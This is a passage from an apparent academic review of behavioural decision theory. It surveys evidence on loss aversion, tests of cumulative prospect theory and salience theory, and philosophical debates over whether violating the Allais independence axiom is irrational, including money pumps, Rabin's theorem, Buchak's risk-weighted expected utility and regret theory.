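The replies differed in how much they conceded. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called the conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. Another reply, *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* (2018), questioned whether the status quo is a neutral zero point and suggested that people may use several reference points at once. If so, an experimenter who assumes only one may misclassify gains and losses.

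Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered with data on 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. People with more education, knowledge or experience were less loss averse, and older people were more loss averse. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. The researchers argue that this counts against status quo bias, because experience with a product should strengthen people's attachment to what they have.

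The estimate of loss aversion, λ, depends heavily on the list of bets. The 360 car buyers could accept or refuse a series of coin tosses, each with a gain of €6 and a loss of between €2 and €7. The researchers calculated λ by dividing 6 by the smallest loss that a person refused. Only the last bet has a negative expected value, so the list gives people five chances to show caution or neutrality and one to show a taste for bad bets. Someone who accepted the first three bets and refused the rest, perhaps because the middle of the list seemed a sensible place to stop, would get a λ of 1.2 and count as loss averse.

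In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) gave people more opportunity to show loss tolerance, their term for giving losses less weight than gains. They surveyed 3,000 people in representative US samples, using real payments and a computer that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. About half the participants were loss tolerant.

A single question makes the point without any fitted model. Participants could accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, or take nothing:

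| Group | Share who accepted the bet | Experts' average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative US sample | 60% | 30% |
| University of Pittsburgh students | 28% | 31% |

With the 1992 curves for money and probability, a person would accept this bet only if λ were below about 0.79. Status quo bias cannot explain why participants accepted it, because the alternative was to do nothing. A general liking for gambling doesn't explain it either. When no loss was possible, only 39 percent of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49 percent of the students. The researchers provided the survey money, which could make people careless with it, but a model in which participants knew they could not really lose fitted their choices badly.

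The students in Chapman and colleagues' study were similar to the people in earlier experiments. Between 16 and 32 percent of them were loss tolerant, depending on the sample and the measurement, compared with an average of 33 percent in eleven earlier studies. This suggests that the usual estimates of λ are too high for the general population because researchers often recruit students. It also conflicts with the results of Mrkva and colleagues, who found less loss aversion among educated people, while Chapman and colleagues found more among people with high cognitive ability. The two studies measured different traits and asked different questions, but they leave open which groups are the most loss averse.

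Some critics hold that loss aversion fades or reverses when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon tested this in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*. They compared small stakes with stakes 200 times as large, using a method that separates loss aversion from the curvature of the value function and from probability weighting. They found that loss aversion does not depend on large stakes.

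These results are stronger evidence against assigning everyone a λ of about 2 than against prospect theory itself. Chapman and colleagues point out that loss-tolerant people also treat gains and losses differently, as Kahneman and Tversky claimed. The trait was about as stable over time as risk aversion, and loss-tolerant people reported more gambling, more of their assets in stocks and more recent financial shocks. An average λ hides this variation. If one person gives losses double weight and another gives them half weight, their biases are equal and opposite, but their mean λ is 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion.

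### Does a payoff's weight depend on its rank?

The 1992 version of prospect theory makes the weight of a payoff depend on how it ranks among the others. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested this in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020). They started with lotteries with three possible payoffs, X, Y and Z, ranked from best to worst. They raised Y by a few dollars and asked how far Z would have to fall to cancel the improvement. The answer depends on the weight of Y relative to that of Z. They then lowered X to between Y and Z, which made Y the best payoff without changing its size or probability.

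Suppose that X has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. The 1992 formula gives these weights:

| Position of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z | Fall in Z that offsets a $5 rise in Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above Y | 0.164 | 0.466 | $1.76 |
| Between Y and Z | 0.318 | 0.466 | $3.41 |

(The last column ignores the slight curvature of the value function.) The required fall should nearly double. Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign that it changed with rank, and the usual estimates of the theory's parameters implied a change about ten times as large as anything they observed. A nearly straight weighting function would also explain the lack of change, but they ruled that out by showing that changing the probabilities did alter the relative weights.

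Going back to the 1979 version of prospect theory, which weights each outcome's probability separately, does not solve the problem. That version implies that people will pay extra for a prize that has been split into two slightly different ones, which would lead them to violate dominance. Bernheim and Sprenger did not find these violations. They suggested instead that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

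Peter Wakker, an economist who has done much to develop the 1992 theory, published a criticism in 2023. He argued that the experiment captured familiar rules of thumb rather than people's real preferences. One such rule is cancellation, an editing step in the 1979 theory. Because X is the same in both options, a participant who uses cancellation will ignore X wherever it ranks. Wakker also objected that other researchers had reported violations of rank dependence long before, and that the evidence for a dislike of many outcomes was no stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

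If cancellation explains the result, the result does not refute the formula, but the formula no longer predicts choices between lotteries that visibly share a payoff. The 1979 and 1992 formulas work in the same way for lotteries with at most two possible payoffs, counting a payoff of zero as one of them. Both the certainty effect and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes rest on such lotteries, so the dispute about rank does not affect either.

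### Support for salience theory

Experiments on salience theory since 2012 have mostly changed how two lotteries' draws are linked while keeping each lottery the same. Salience theory, unlike prospect theory's formulas, predicts that the Allais reversal disappears when a single draw determines both lotteries' outcomes.

*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) reports the most informative of the supportive experiments. At the University of Lausanne, 283 subjects made 84 or 93 choices each, many of them variants of the Allais questions, and earned about 58 Swiss francs on average. The predicted reversal occurred in 28.3 percent of possible cases with separate draws and 16.9 percent with a shared draw. Reversals in the opposite direction, which neither theory allows, were equally common in both conditions. After Bruhin and colleagues subtracted these as noise, the predicted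 reversal was more than twice as common with separate draws as with a shared draw. Prospect theory cannot explain this difference, and salience theory cannot explain the reversals that remained with a shared draw.

Bruhin and colleagues then fitted a model that assumes three types of people and assigns each subject to the one that fits best:

| Type | Share of subjects | Choices the model gets right | Preference reversals |
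| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect theory | 38% | 76% | 26% |
| Salience theory | 34% | 83% | 43% |
| Expected utility | 28% | 64% | 33% |

Almost everyone fell clearly into one type. The last column shows the rate of reversals, minus those in the unexpected direction, on a separate set of questions that the researchers did not use for the sorting. Only salience theory predicts any reversals. The salience group had the highest rate, which suggests that the sorting captured a real difference between people. But the other two groups also showed reversals when they should have shown none, and the model underestimated the rate in all three groups by about 27 percentage points.

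The groups also fit the theories they are named after less closely than the names suggest. The expected-utility group was the noisiest, and a rule of always picking the lottery with the higher expected value predicted 61 percent of its choices, almost as many as the fitted model did. Some of its members may be people whose choices none of the theories fits well. The salience group had an average δ of 0.924, which is much closer to undistorted weighting than the reference value of 0.7, and its utility function was sharply curved.

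That curvature changes how the theory explains the Allais pair. With a straight value function, the local thinker chooses the sure 2,400 (lottery B) because of salience. With this group's curve, ordinary risk aversion alone leads to that choice, even at a δ of 1. Salience matters only in the second question, where any δ below about 0.96 changes the choice from D to C. The average member of the group is a very risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who gives slightly more weight to prizes that stand out.

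Other studies found signs of local thinking. Königsheim and colleagues, who classified decisions instead of people and used far fewer lottery choices, found support for both prospect theory and salience theory. Bruhin and colleagues report that Frydman and Mormann (2018) found local thinking in about half of their subjects. Frydman and Mormann also found that people valued lotteries differently after seeing a third one that they could not choose, an effect that salience theory allows but regret theory does not. In an investment task, Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2025) found the effect that salience theory predicts.

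### Event-splitting

Changing the link between two draws usually changes the picture on the screen as well. Take a 33 percent chance of 125 (C) and a 34 percent chance of 120 (D), a scaled-down version of the second Allais question. If one draw decides both, three columns are enough to show every combination of payoffs. Separate draws need four:

| Display | Columns where C pays | Columns where D pays |
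| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared draw | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Separate draws | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Someone who ignores the probabilities and averages the columns would value C at about 42 and D at 80 with a shared draw, and so choose D. With separate draws they would value C at 62.5 and D at 60, and so switch to C. In the first Allais question, which has three columns either way, they would take the sure 120. This person would show the Allais reversal when the draws are separate but not when they are shared, as salience theory predicts, without attending to contrasts between payoffs.

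Real people are not so crude, but they may give extra weight to a payoff that appears in more columns. To find out, Loewenfeld and Zheng ran the experiment described in *Salience or event-splitting?* with 296 students in Beijing in 2021, who earned about 41 yuan on average. About half of them saw the usual three or four columns. The others always saw five, arranged so that each payoff appeared equally often whatever the link between the draws (the probabilities here are rounded):

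| | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, both versions | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, shared draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| D, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Loewenfeld and Zheng measured how much more common the Allais pattern became, net of the opposite pattern, when they went from a shared draw to separate draws. They used three sets of payoffs:

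| Payoffs | Usual display | Five columns throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125, 120 and 0 | +46 points | +11 points |
| 95, 76 and 5 | +24 points | −1 point |
| 145, 104 and 22 | +28 points | −14 points |
| All three together | +33 points | −1 point |

The usual display reproduced the effect that supporters of salience theory had reported. With five columns throughout, the average effect disappeared. Choices in the first set, which is closest to the original Allais questions, still shifted in the predicted direction, but those in the third shifted significantly the other way. Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned in advance to analyse only the combined data, where the margin of error rules out an average effect of more than about 4 points in salience theory's favour. A small effect for particular payoffs remains possible.

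Bruhin and colleagues had considered this objection. Half of their subjects saw separate draws as two ordinary lotteries side by side, without a table of joint outcomes. They reasoned that event-splitting should matter most in the table, where repeated payoffs are easiest to notice, yet choices differed more between separate and shared draws in the side-by-side format. Loewenfeld and Zheng reply that this format has the same flaw. Side by side, each payoff of C and D appears once, but in the shared-draw table C's zero and D's prize each appear twice. A person who averages the payoffs on the screen would again switch from D to C. So neither format isolates the effect of linking the draws, and Bruhin and colleagues' salience group may include people who respond to the display.

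A second test used pairs of lotteries with the same average and the same variance. In one pair, which averages 108, the first lottery pays 135 with 64 percent probability and 60 otherwise, and the second pays 81 with 64 percent probability and 156 otherwise. If the draws are linked so that the second lottery pays 156 when the first pays 60, that contrast is the largest and favours the second lottery. If high payoffs come up together as often as possible, the largest contrast is 135 against 81, which favours the first.

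In 2020 Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster reported a shift of about 13 points in the predicted direction for pairs like this one. Loewenfeld and Zheng tried to replicate the result but found a shift of 14 points in the opposite direction, which they could not explain. When they held the number of columns constant, the share choosing the second lottery hardly changed (53 percent against 51). Two further studies, one by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, reproduced the original result with the original display. But after controlling for event-splitting, none of the three teams found the effect that salience theory predicts, and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

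In Loewenfeld and Zheng's later experiments, reported in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, aggregate choices did respond to how the draws were linked, but in the opposite direction from the one salience theory predicts. The theory's most distinctive prediction, about how this link affects choices, therefore has the weakest support. Event-splitting in the Allais displays does not undermine the theory's other evidence, such as the effect of a third lottery that nobody can choose, which comes from tests of a different kind.

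### Which people set the standard?

A group's average choices may not describe anyone in it. If everyone in Bruhin and colleagues' prospect-theory and salience groups reversed whenever their theory permits it, 72 percent of subjects would show the Allais pattern with separate draws and 38 percent with a shared draw. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that a typical person has a mix of both tendencies, although each subject in this hypothetical case follows one theory perfectly. The actual rates, 28 and 17 percent, are much lower because the theories do not predict a reversal for every set of payoffs and people choose inconsistently.

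A person who gave the majority answer to every question would therefore be unusual. They would show all the reversals that Millroth and colleagues looked for, which none of the participants did, and they would always answer the same question the same way. Matching the majority on one question is weak evidence of choosing as people do, and a harder test is to match how people's answers vary and how one person's answers relate to each other.

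The choice of population can also reverse the result. When offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 72 percent of the Pittsburgh students refused, compared with 40 percent of American adults. Refusing would therefore count as typical human behavior if the students were the standard, but not if the general population were. The display also matters. In Beijing, the same lotteries produced a large effect or none, depending on the number of columns.

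Bruhin and colleagues predicted preference reversals better with three sets of parameters, one for each type of person, than with parameters fitted to each individual, because the individual estimates absorbed too much noise. The three types also fitted the original choices better than any model of a single average chooser. On this evidence, a few typical patterns, with their shares in a named population, make a better human standard than one set of parameters. However, because of event-splitting, it is uncertain whether one of these patterns should be called salience.

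## Is it irrational to depart from expected utility?

Most people who answer the Allais pair prefer a sure 2,400 (B) to a gamble with a slightly higher average (A), and then prefer a 33 percent chance of 2,500 (C) to a 34 percent chance of 2,400 (D). Together, these answers violate the independence axiom. Economists and philosophers have argued since 1952 about whether the answers or the axiom should be rejected.

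### Savage and Allais

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais put a version of the two questions to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was building a theory of expected utility on his own axioms. Savage gave the common answers, which violated one of his axioms. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explained why he had changed his mind. He laid out the options as 100 numbered tickets and saw that most tickets paid the same whichever option he chose. Both problems then came down to whether, on the remaining tickets, he preferred the smaller prize for certain or a very good chance of the larger one. He preferred the certain prize, so he kept his first answer and reversed his second. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with his verdict that he had "corrected an error".

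Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong. But he thought he had made a mistake by holding two preferences that conflicted with a principle he accepted, which he called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. If the businessman would buy knowing that the Democrat will win, and would also buy knowing that the Republican will win, he should buy without knowing who will win.

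Allais did not accept the principle for choices like these. He thought that a rational person could care about how widely the results of a gamble are spread as well as about their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his proposal as expected utility plus a term that depends on the gamble's standard deviation and skewness. The simplest version takes the average payoff and subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation:

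| Lottery | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,409 | 247 | 2,384 |
| B | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| C | 825 | 1,176 | 707 |
| D | 816 | 1,137 | 702 |

This chooser takes B and C. The tickets Savage ignored matter here because they determine whether the small risk of getting nothing widens an already large spread of outcomes or creates a spread where there was none.

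The simple version has a serious flaw because it can violate dominance. A free half-percent chance of winning 10,000 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 705, so its score is below zero and the chooser turns it down. Allais's skewness term can fix this case by raising the value of long shots, but a theory of this kind needs some guarantee that it never ranks a free chance of a prize below getting nothing.

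Savage and Allais also disagreed about what an axiom is. According to *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), Savage treated axioms as generalised characterisations, while Allais treated each one as an empirical claim that observation could refute. So when sensible people violated an axiom, Allais counted their choices as evidence against it, but for Savage those choices could show only that sensible people make mistakes.

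### Choosing in two steps

Savage's table is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the shared tickets are irrelevant. Arguments from sequential choice are meant to show that anyone who disagrees will end up worse off.

Suppose the draw happens in two steps. The first step decides whether the ticket is one of the 66 that both options share:

| | Tickets 35–100 (probability 0.66) | Tickets 1–34 (probability 0.34) |
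| --- | --- | --- |
| First problem | Receive 2,400 | Choose between a sure 2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500 |
| Second problem | Receive nothing | Choose between a sure 2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500 |

Planning to take the sure 2,400 amounts to choosing B in the first problem and D in the second, while planning to gamble amounts to choosing A in the first and C in the second. Someone with the common preferences therefore plans to take the sure money in the first problem and to gamble in the second. But once a ticket from 1 to 34 comes up, the two problems are identical. If only what can still happen matters, the person will choose the same way in both, and so must abandon one of the two plans.

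A dealer can turn this into a loss. Suppose someone owns lottery C and would choose the sure 2,400 when the moment came, as a person with prospect theory's 1992 estimates would. They know that if a ticket from 1 to 34 comes up, the dealer will offer them 2,400 in exchange for their gamble. They foresee that they will accept, so they in effect own D. Since they prefer C, they pay the dealer a fee in advance to withdraw the offer. With the 1992 estimates they would pay 5, even though the fee counts as a loss whenever C pays nothing. They now have C minus 5, whichever ticket comes up, when they could have had C for free by refusing the exchange later.

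In the first problem, someone who would gamble when the moment came loses money. They own the sure 2,400, foresee that they will exchange it for the gamble if they can, and pay to prevent the exchange.

A related argument, which goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, applies to anyone who gives the common answers. Suppose a coin toss gives such a person A if it lands heads and D if it lands tails. After the toss, they pay 1 to swap A for B or D for C. But a coin toss between A and D offers the same chances as one between B and C, namely 16.5 percent for 2,500, 50 percent for 2,400 and 33.5 percent for nothing. The person has therefore paid 1 for the chances they started with. Gustafsson develops this argument in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* to argue that the common Allais preferences are irrational.

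Real people might escape the dealer by accident, because most players in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game ignored the first stage and chose the sure prize in advance. When the second problem is presented in stages, such a player never plans to gamble and so has no plan to abandon. The dealer could exploit them only by first showing them C and D as ordinary one-stage lotteries. They would then lose money because of how they responded to the presentation, which is a failure of invariance, and not because of a settled attitude to risk.

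### Foresight and resolute choice

The owner of lottery C pays the dealer because they look ahead, so foresight does not protect them.

Foresight seems a more promising defence of cyclic preferences, since the traditional money pump exploits only people who trade without thinking about the next offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that this defence fails too. Their money pump works on salience theory's local thinker. Among the three-ticket lotteries, even with L's best payoff raised to 21, the local thinker prefers M to L, N to M and L to N. Suppose the local thinker owns L and will receive up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the game.

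1. Pay 1 and keep L.
2. Swap L for N.
3. Swap L for M.

The local thinker reasons backwards from the third offer, which they would accept because they prefer M to L. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with M, and they prefer N, so they would accept the second offer too. Refusing the first would leave them with N, and they prefer L even after paying 1. So they pay 1 for L, which they already own and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

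Critics objected that earlier versions required the person to trust their own rationality even after acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this by using problems in which every move the reasoning supports ends the game.

Resolute choice is a better defence. A resolute person chooses the plan they like best at the start and carries it out. If they planned to gamble in the second Allais problem, they turn down the 2,400 when the dealer offers it, and they never need to pay a fee. But if they still prefer the sure 2,400 when it is offered, they are acting against their own preference. If the plan has changed their preference, they no longer have the preferences they set out to defend.

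A defender can answer that the past may properly change what someone wants. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child without a toss. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner instead of tossing again, because the first toss has made this fair. It is harder to find a similar reason in the Allais problems. Someone who draws ticket 20 has the same money and the same options whether the other tickets would have paid 2,400 or nothing, so the other tickets can matter only through how that person feels about them.

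Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only an near-money pump. The argument for independence assumes that a rational person considers only what can still happen, and someone with the Allais preferences has a reason to reject that assumption. If they do, they have to explain how much the outcomes that can no longer happen should still matter to their choice.

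### Rabin's theorem

Expected utility theory attributes all risk aversion to a flattening utility curve, and Rabin's theorem shows that this quickly leads to absurd results.

Suppose that someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would refuse it at any level of wealth. For this person, the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 they own. The average dollar in the next $110 is therefore worth less than 10/11 of the average dollar in the last $100. Because the curve flattens, it is also worth less than 10/11 of the average dollar in the last $110. The same comparison holds everywhere on the scale, so each block of $110 is worth less than 10/11 of the block below it. If the last $110 is worth 110 units of utility, the totals are:

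| Change in wealth | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Gain $110 | Less than 100 |
| Gain $220 | Less than 191 |
| Gain any sum, however large | Less than 1,100 |
| Lose $110 | 110 |
| Lose $220 | More than 231 |
| Lose $990 | More than 1,493 |

No prize can make up for an equal chance of losing $1,000.

The conclusion barely changes if the person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Someone who would start accepting it once they were $5,500 richer would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $50,000. Ordinary utility curves do not produce these refusals. A person with square-root utility, for example, accepts the small bet once they have more than about $551.

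Given the theorem, a consistent defender of expected utility must hold that people with some savings are wrong to refuse small favourable bets. This view is possible, but it makes a very common kind of caution a mistake. Others conclude that the shape of the utility curve cannot be the only source of reasonable caution. Armendt, for example, takes the theorem in *On Risk and Rationality* as strong evidence that concave utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

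### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak has the most developed theory of how caution can be rational without diminishing marginal utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates it with two coffee drinkers. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys each of several cups as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a very good chance of more. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory has to represent both drinkers as having diminishing marginal utility, although only the first gets less from a second cup.

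Buchak's theory, which she published in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), describes the second drinker with a risk function *r*. Order a gamble's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *xₙ*, and let *Pᵢ* be the probability of getting at least *xᵢ*. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)) + … + *r*(*Pₙ*)(*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ*₋₁)).

The chooser starts from the worst outcome, since they are sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting that improvement. The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r* is convex, improvements that come only in the luckier cases get less weight than their probability.

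Take a person whose utility is simply the amount of money, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.3. They value the Allais lotteries like this:

A = 0.987 × 2,400 + 0.2366 × 100 ≈ 2,393

B = 2,400

C = 0.2366 × 2,500 ≈ 591.6

D = 0.2460 × 2,400 ≈ 590.4

They choose B and C. This depends on the risk function, since a more cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would choose B and D. With linear utility, only exponents between about 1.16 and 1.36 produce the common choices. The first person also avoids Rabin's absurd result. Since their *r*(0.5) is about 0.41, they refuse to risk $100 to win $110, but they would risk $1,000 to win anything above about $1,460.

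In Buchak's account, a rational person is free to choose *r* because utilities and probabilities don't determine how much a good worst case is worth compared with a chance of something better. Utilities measure how much someone wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely they think it is. Someone who makes a choice once will get one outcome, not the average. Buchak therefore lets each person set this trade-off, which expected utility theory fixes for everyone, but her theory still requires them to obey transitivity and dominance.

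Giving up independence can lead a person to turn down free information. Suppose the person above must choose between A and B, and can first find out for free whether the ticket number is 34 or lower. If it is, they will value the gamble at about 2,405 and take it over the sure 2,400. If it isn't, they receive 2,400 either way. Looking first therefore gives them A, which they now value at 2,393, while choosing without looking gives them B, so they prefer not to look. Buchak's critics find this hard to accept in a rational person, though it is the same conflict of plans that the dealer exploits.

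The philosophers Thoma and Weisberg raise another objection, about what counts as an outcome. The theory weights outcomes by how they rank, but a prize of 2,400 is only one part of a person's future, which also contains many larger uncertainties about health, work and family. Once those are included, winning nothing is no longer the worst outcome, and a sure 2,400 becomes less attractive. For a person with linear utility, a gamble that is small compared with their other uncertainties adds almost exactly its expected value, whatever the shape of *r*. They would then choose A and C and accept Rabin's small bet. A defender of the theory could let people consider each choice in isolation, but would then have to explain why a rational person may ignore the rest of their life.

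*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) starts from the central idea of risk-weighted expected utility, that an outcome's weight should depend on the chance of doing better as well as on the outcome's own probability.

### Choosing to avoid regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who published regret theory in 1982, defended a more radical departure. They held that it is rational to make choices that avoid regret, even though this can make a person's preferences intransitive.

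Regret can also lead to violations of dominance. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give this example, with payoffs in euros:

| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

The two lotteries have the same chance of paying 30, but X has a 62 percent chance of paying at least 9 and Y only 58 percent. X is therefore better if only payoffs and probabilities matter. But someone who chooses X has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing when Y would have paid 30, which is the largest possible regret. In an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, in pounds, 42 percent of 90 people chose the equivalent of Y. A little regret is enough to explain their choice. If the weight people gave each difference between payoffs grew as its 1.1th power, instead of in proportion,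 they would prefer Y.

One defense of the regret-averse person keeps expected utility theory but redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 may be a different outcome from just getting nothing. A risk-neutral person could then choose B and C if the regret were as bad as losing more than 900, because A's average is 9 higher than B's and the regret has a probability of 0.01. On this view, the common Allais answers don't violate the independence axiom, because the monetary payoffs don't fully describe the outcomes. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed a version in which the value of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise.

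Two problems follow. First, if a chooser may treat any two outcomes as different, every set of choices fits expected utility theory. The philosopher John Broome proposes distinguishing outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, but this makes the theory depend on a prior judgment about which feelings are reasonable. Second, the axioms require people to rank lotteries that could not exist. For example, someone would have to compare a sure 100 with a lottery that pays "nothing, after turning down a sure 2,400" on every ticket.

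Regret also gives weaker support to the Allais answers when one draw decides both options. If ticket 1 is drawn, a person who took C gets nothing and knows D would have paid 2,400, just as a person who took A knows B would have. If people regret missing the other option's payoff, they have the same reason for caution in both problems and should take B and D.

A regret-averse person with cyclic preferences can be led by the same three offers as the local thinker to pay for what they already own, even if their feelings are sincere. A defender of regret aversion can reply that people feel differently about L, M and N when all three are available than when they choose between two. This defence is not open to the local thinker, because an eye-catching contrast is not in itself a reason to prefer anything. Regret theory and salience theory can predict identical choices, so the choices alone cannot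 show whether a person has a reason for them.

### What people do when they see the conflict

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that researchers ask people to judge their own choices. If someone wants to change a choice after seeing that it breaks an axiom, the choice was irrational by their own judgment. If they stand by it, the axiom may be the wrong standard for them.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had tried this in 1974 with 29 people and imaginary money. Their subjects answered a version of the Allais pair. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, while the others read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

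Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. At first 87 of them obeyed the axiom, and after reading the arguments 86 did, but many individuals had switched. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 53 percent switched to obeying it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 36 percent switched to the common Allais answers after reading Allais's case. Half of the people persuaded by Savage's case had started with the reverse pattern, A and D, which nobody defends. By the end, the reverse pattern had shrunk to 11 people, while 50 gave the Allais answers. Some of that imbalance comes from the design, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Still, people found Savage's reasoning no more compelling overall than Allais's.

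Nielsen and Rehbeck reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State students, six axioms as diagrams of coloured circles. For each axiom, the subjects decided whether to have a later choice made according to it or to choose for themselves. About 85 percent chose to follow the axiom. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers included reversed axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10 percent accepted these.

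The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. Of those who had accepted the independence axiom, 75 percent broke it at least once. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the choices and the rule, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or keep both. In a later online experiment, 500 people went through a shorter version of this procedure about independence.

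| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
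| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as a better guide to what people want, because the subjects had more information when they made them. The evidence supports this well for transitivity but much less well for independence. Online subjects who had accepted the reversed rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as those who had accepted the real one. Many of the changes may therefore show a willingness to follow rules rather than a recognition of error.

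In the dominance row, however, people changed their choices in only 29 percent of those conflicts, although hardly anyone would argue for taking a worse lottery. Leaving a conflict alone therefore does not show that someone has thought about the axiom and rejected it. They may have been tired or may not have understood the explanation. Dominance and independence both involve mixtures of outcomes, which are harder to follow than a simple ranking of three options.

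In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people, focused on a different axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found that people want to follow the axioms but see violations as mistakes only for that axiom and for transitivity. They found no evidence that people see violations of the independence axiom, which the Allais answers break, as mistakes.

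Herweg and colleagues changed the design in ways that gave people more reason to stand by their choices. They left out the reversed rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They also let everyone reconsider, including people who had not accepted an axiom, and used lotteries such as X and Y in which breaking an axiom avoids regret. Acceptance of the four axioms they tested then ranged from about 40 percent to above 80 percent. Of the violations that people's later answers clearly explained, nearly 70 percent were intentional. The researchers could classify about half the subjects, and 52 percent of these deliberately broke at least one axiom. For dominance, however, intentional violations did not outnumber mistakes.

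The two designs thus produce opposite majorities, and the lotteries and instructions in each favour the answer it produced. The experiments do rule out Savage's experience as a general model, because many people who see the conflict between their choices and the axiom decline a chance to remove it.

### Framing, weighting and losses

Prospect theory combines several departures, and the case for one of them does not carry over to the others.

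Few people defend framing effects as rational. Someone who chooses one programme when the results are described as survivors and another when the same results are described as deaths would have to say that 200 survivors out of 600 and 400 deaths out of 600 are different outcomes, though only the wording differs. Treating regret as part of an outcome is easier to defend, because regret is something the person experiences.

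Probability weighting has serious defenders, but they defend only part of what prospect theory describes. For gains, prospect theory's 1992 formula has the same mathematical form as Buchak's, with the weighting function in place of *r*. The two differ when a loss is possible. The 1992 estimates give the better result of a coin toss between two gains a weight of 0.42. For a coin toss between two losses, they give the worse result a weight of 0.45, which leaves about 0.55 for the better one. If the gains and the losses are two descriptions of the same final sums, a follower of Buchak must use one value of *r*(0.5) for both. Buchak's argument can therefore justify a steady attitude to risk, but not one that changes with the reference point.

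The usual reason for a convex risk function is concern for the worst outcomes, which does not justify overweighting long shots. The person with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.3 gives a 1 percent chance of a prize a weight of 0.0025, while prospect theory's formula gives it 0.055. Buchak's theory permits a risk function that rises steeply near zero, but anyone who uses one to defend buying lottery tickets needs a different argument for it.

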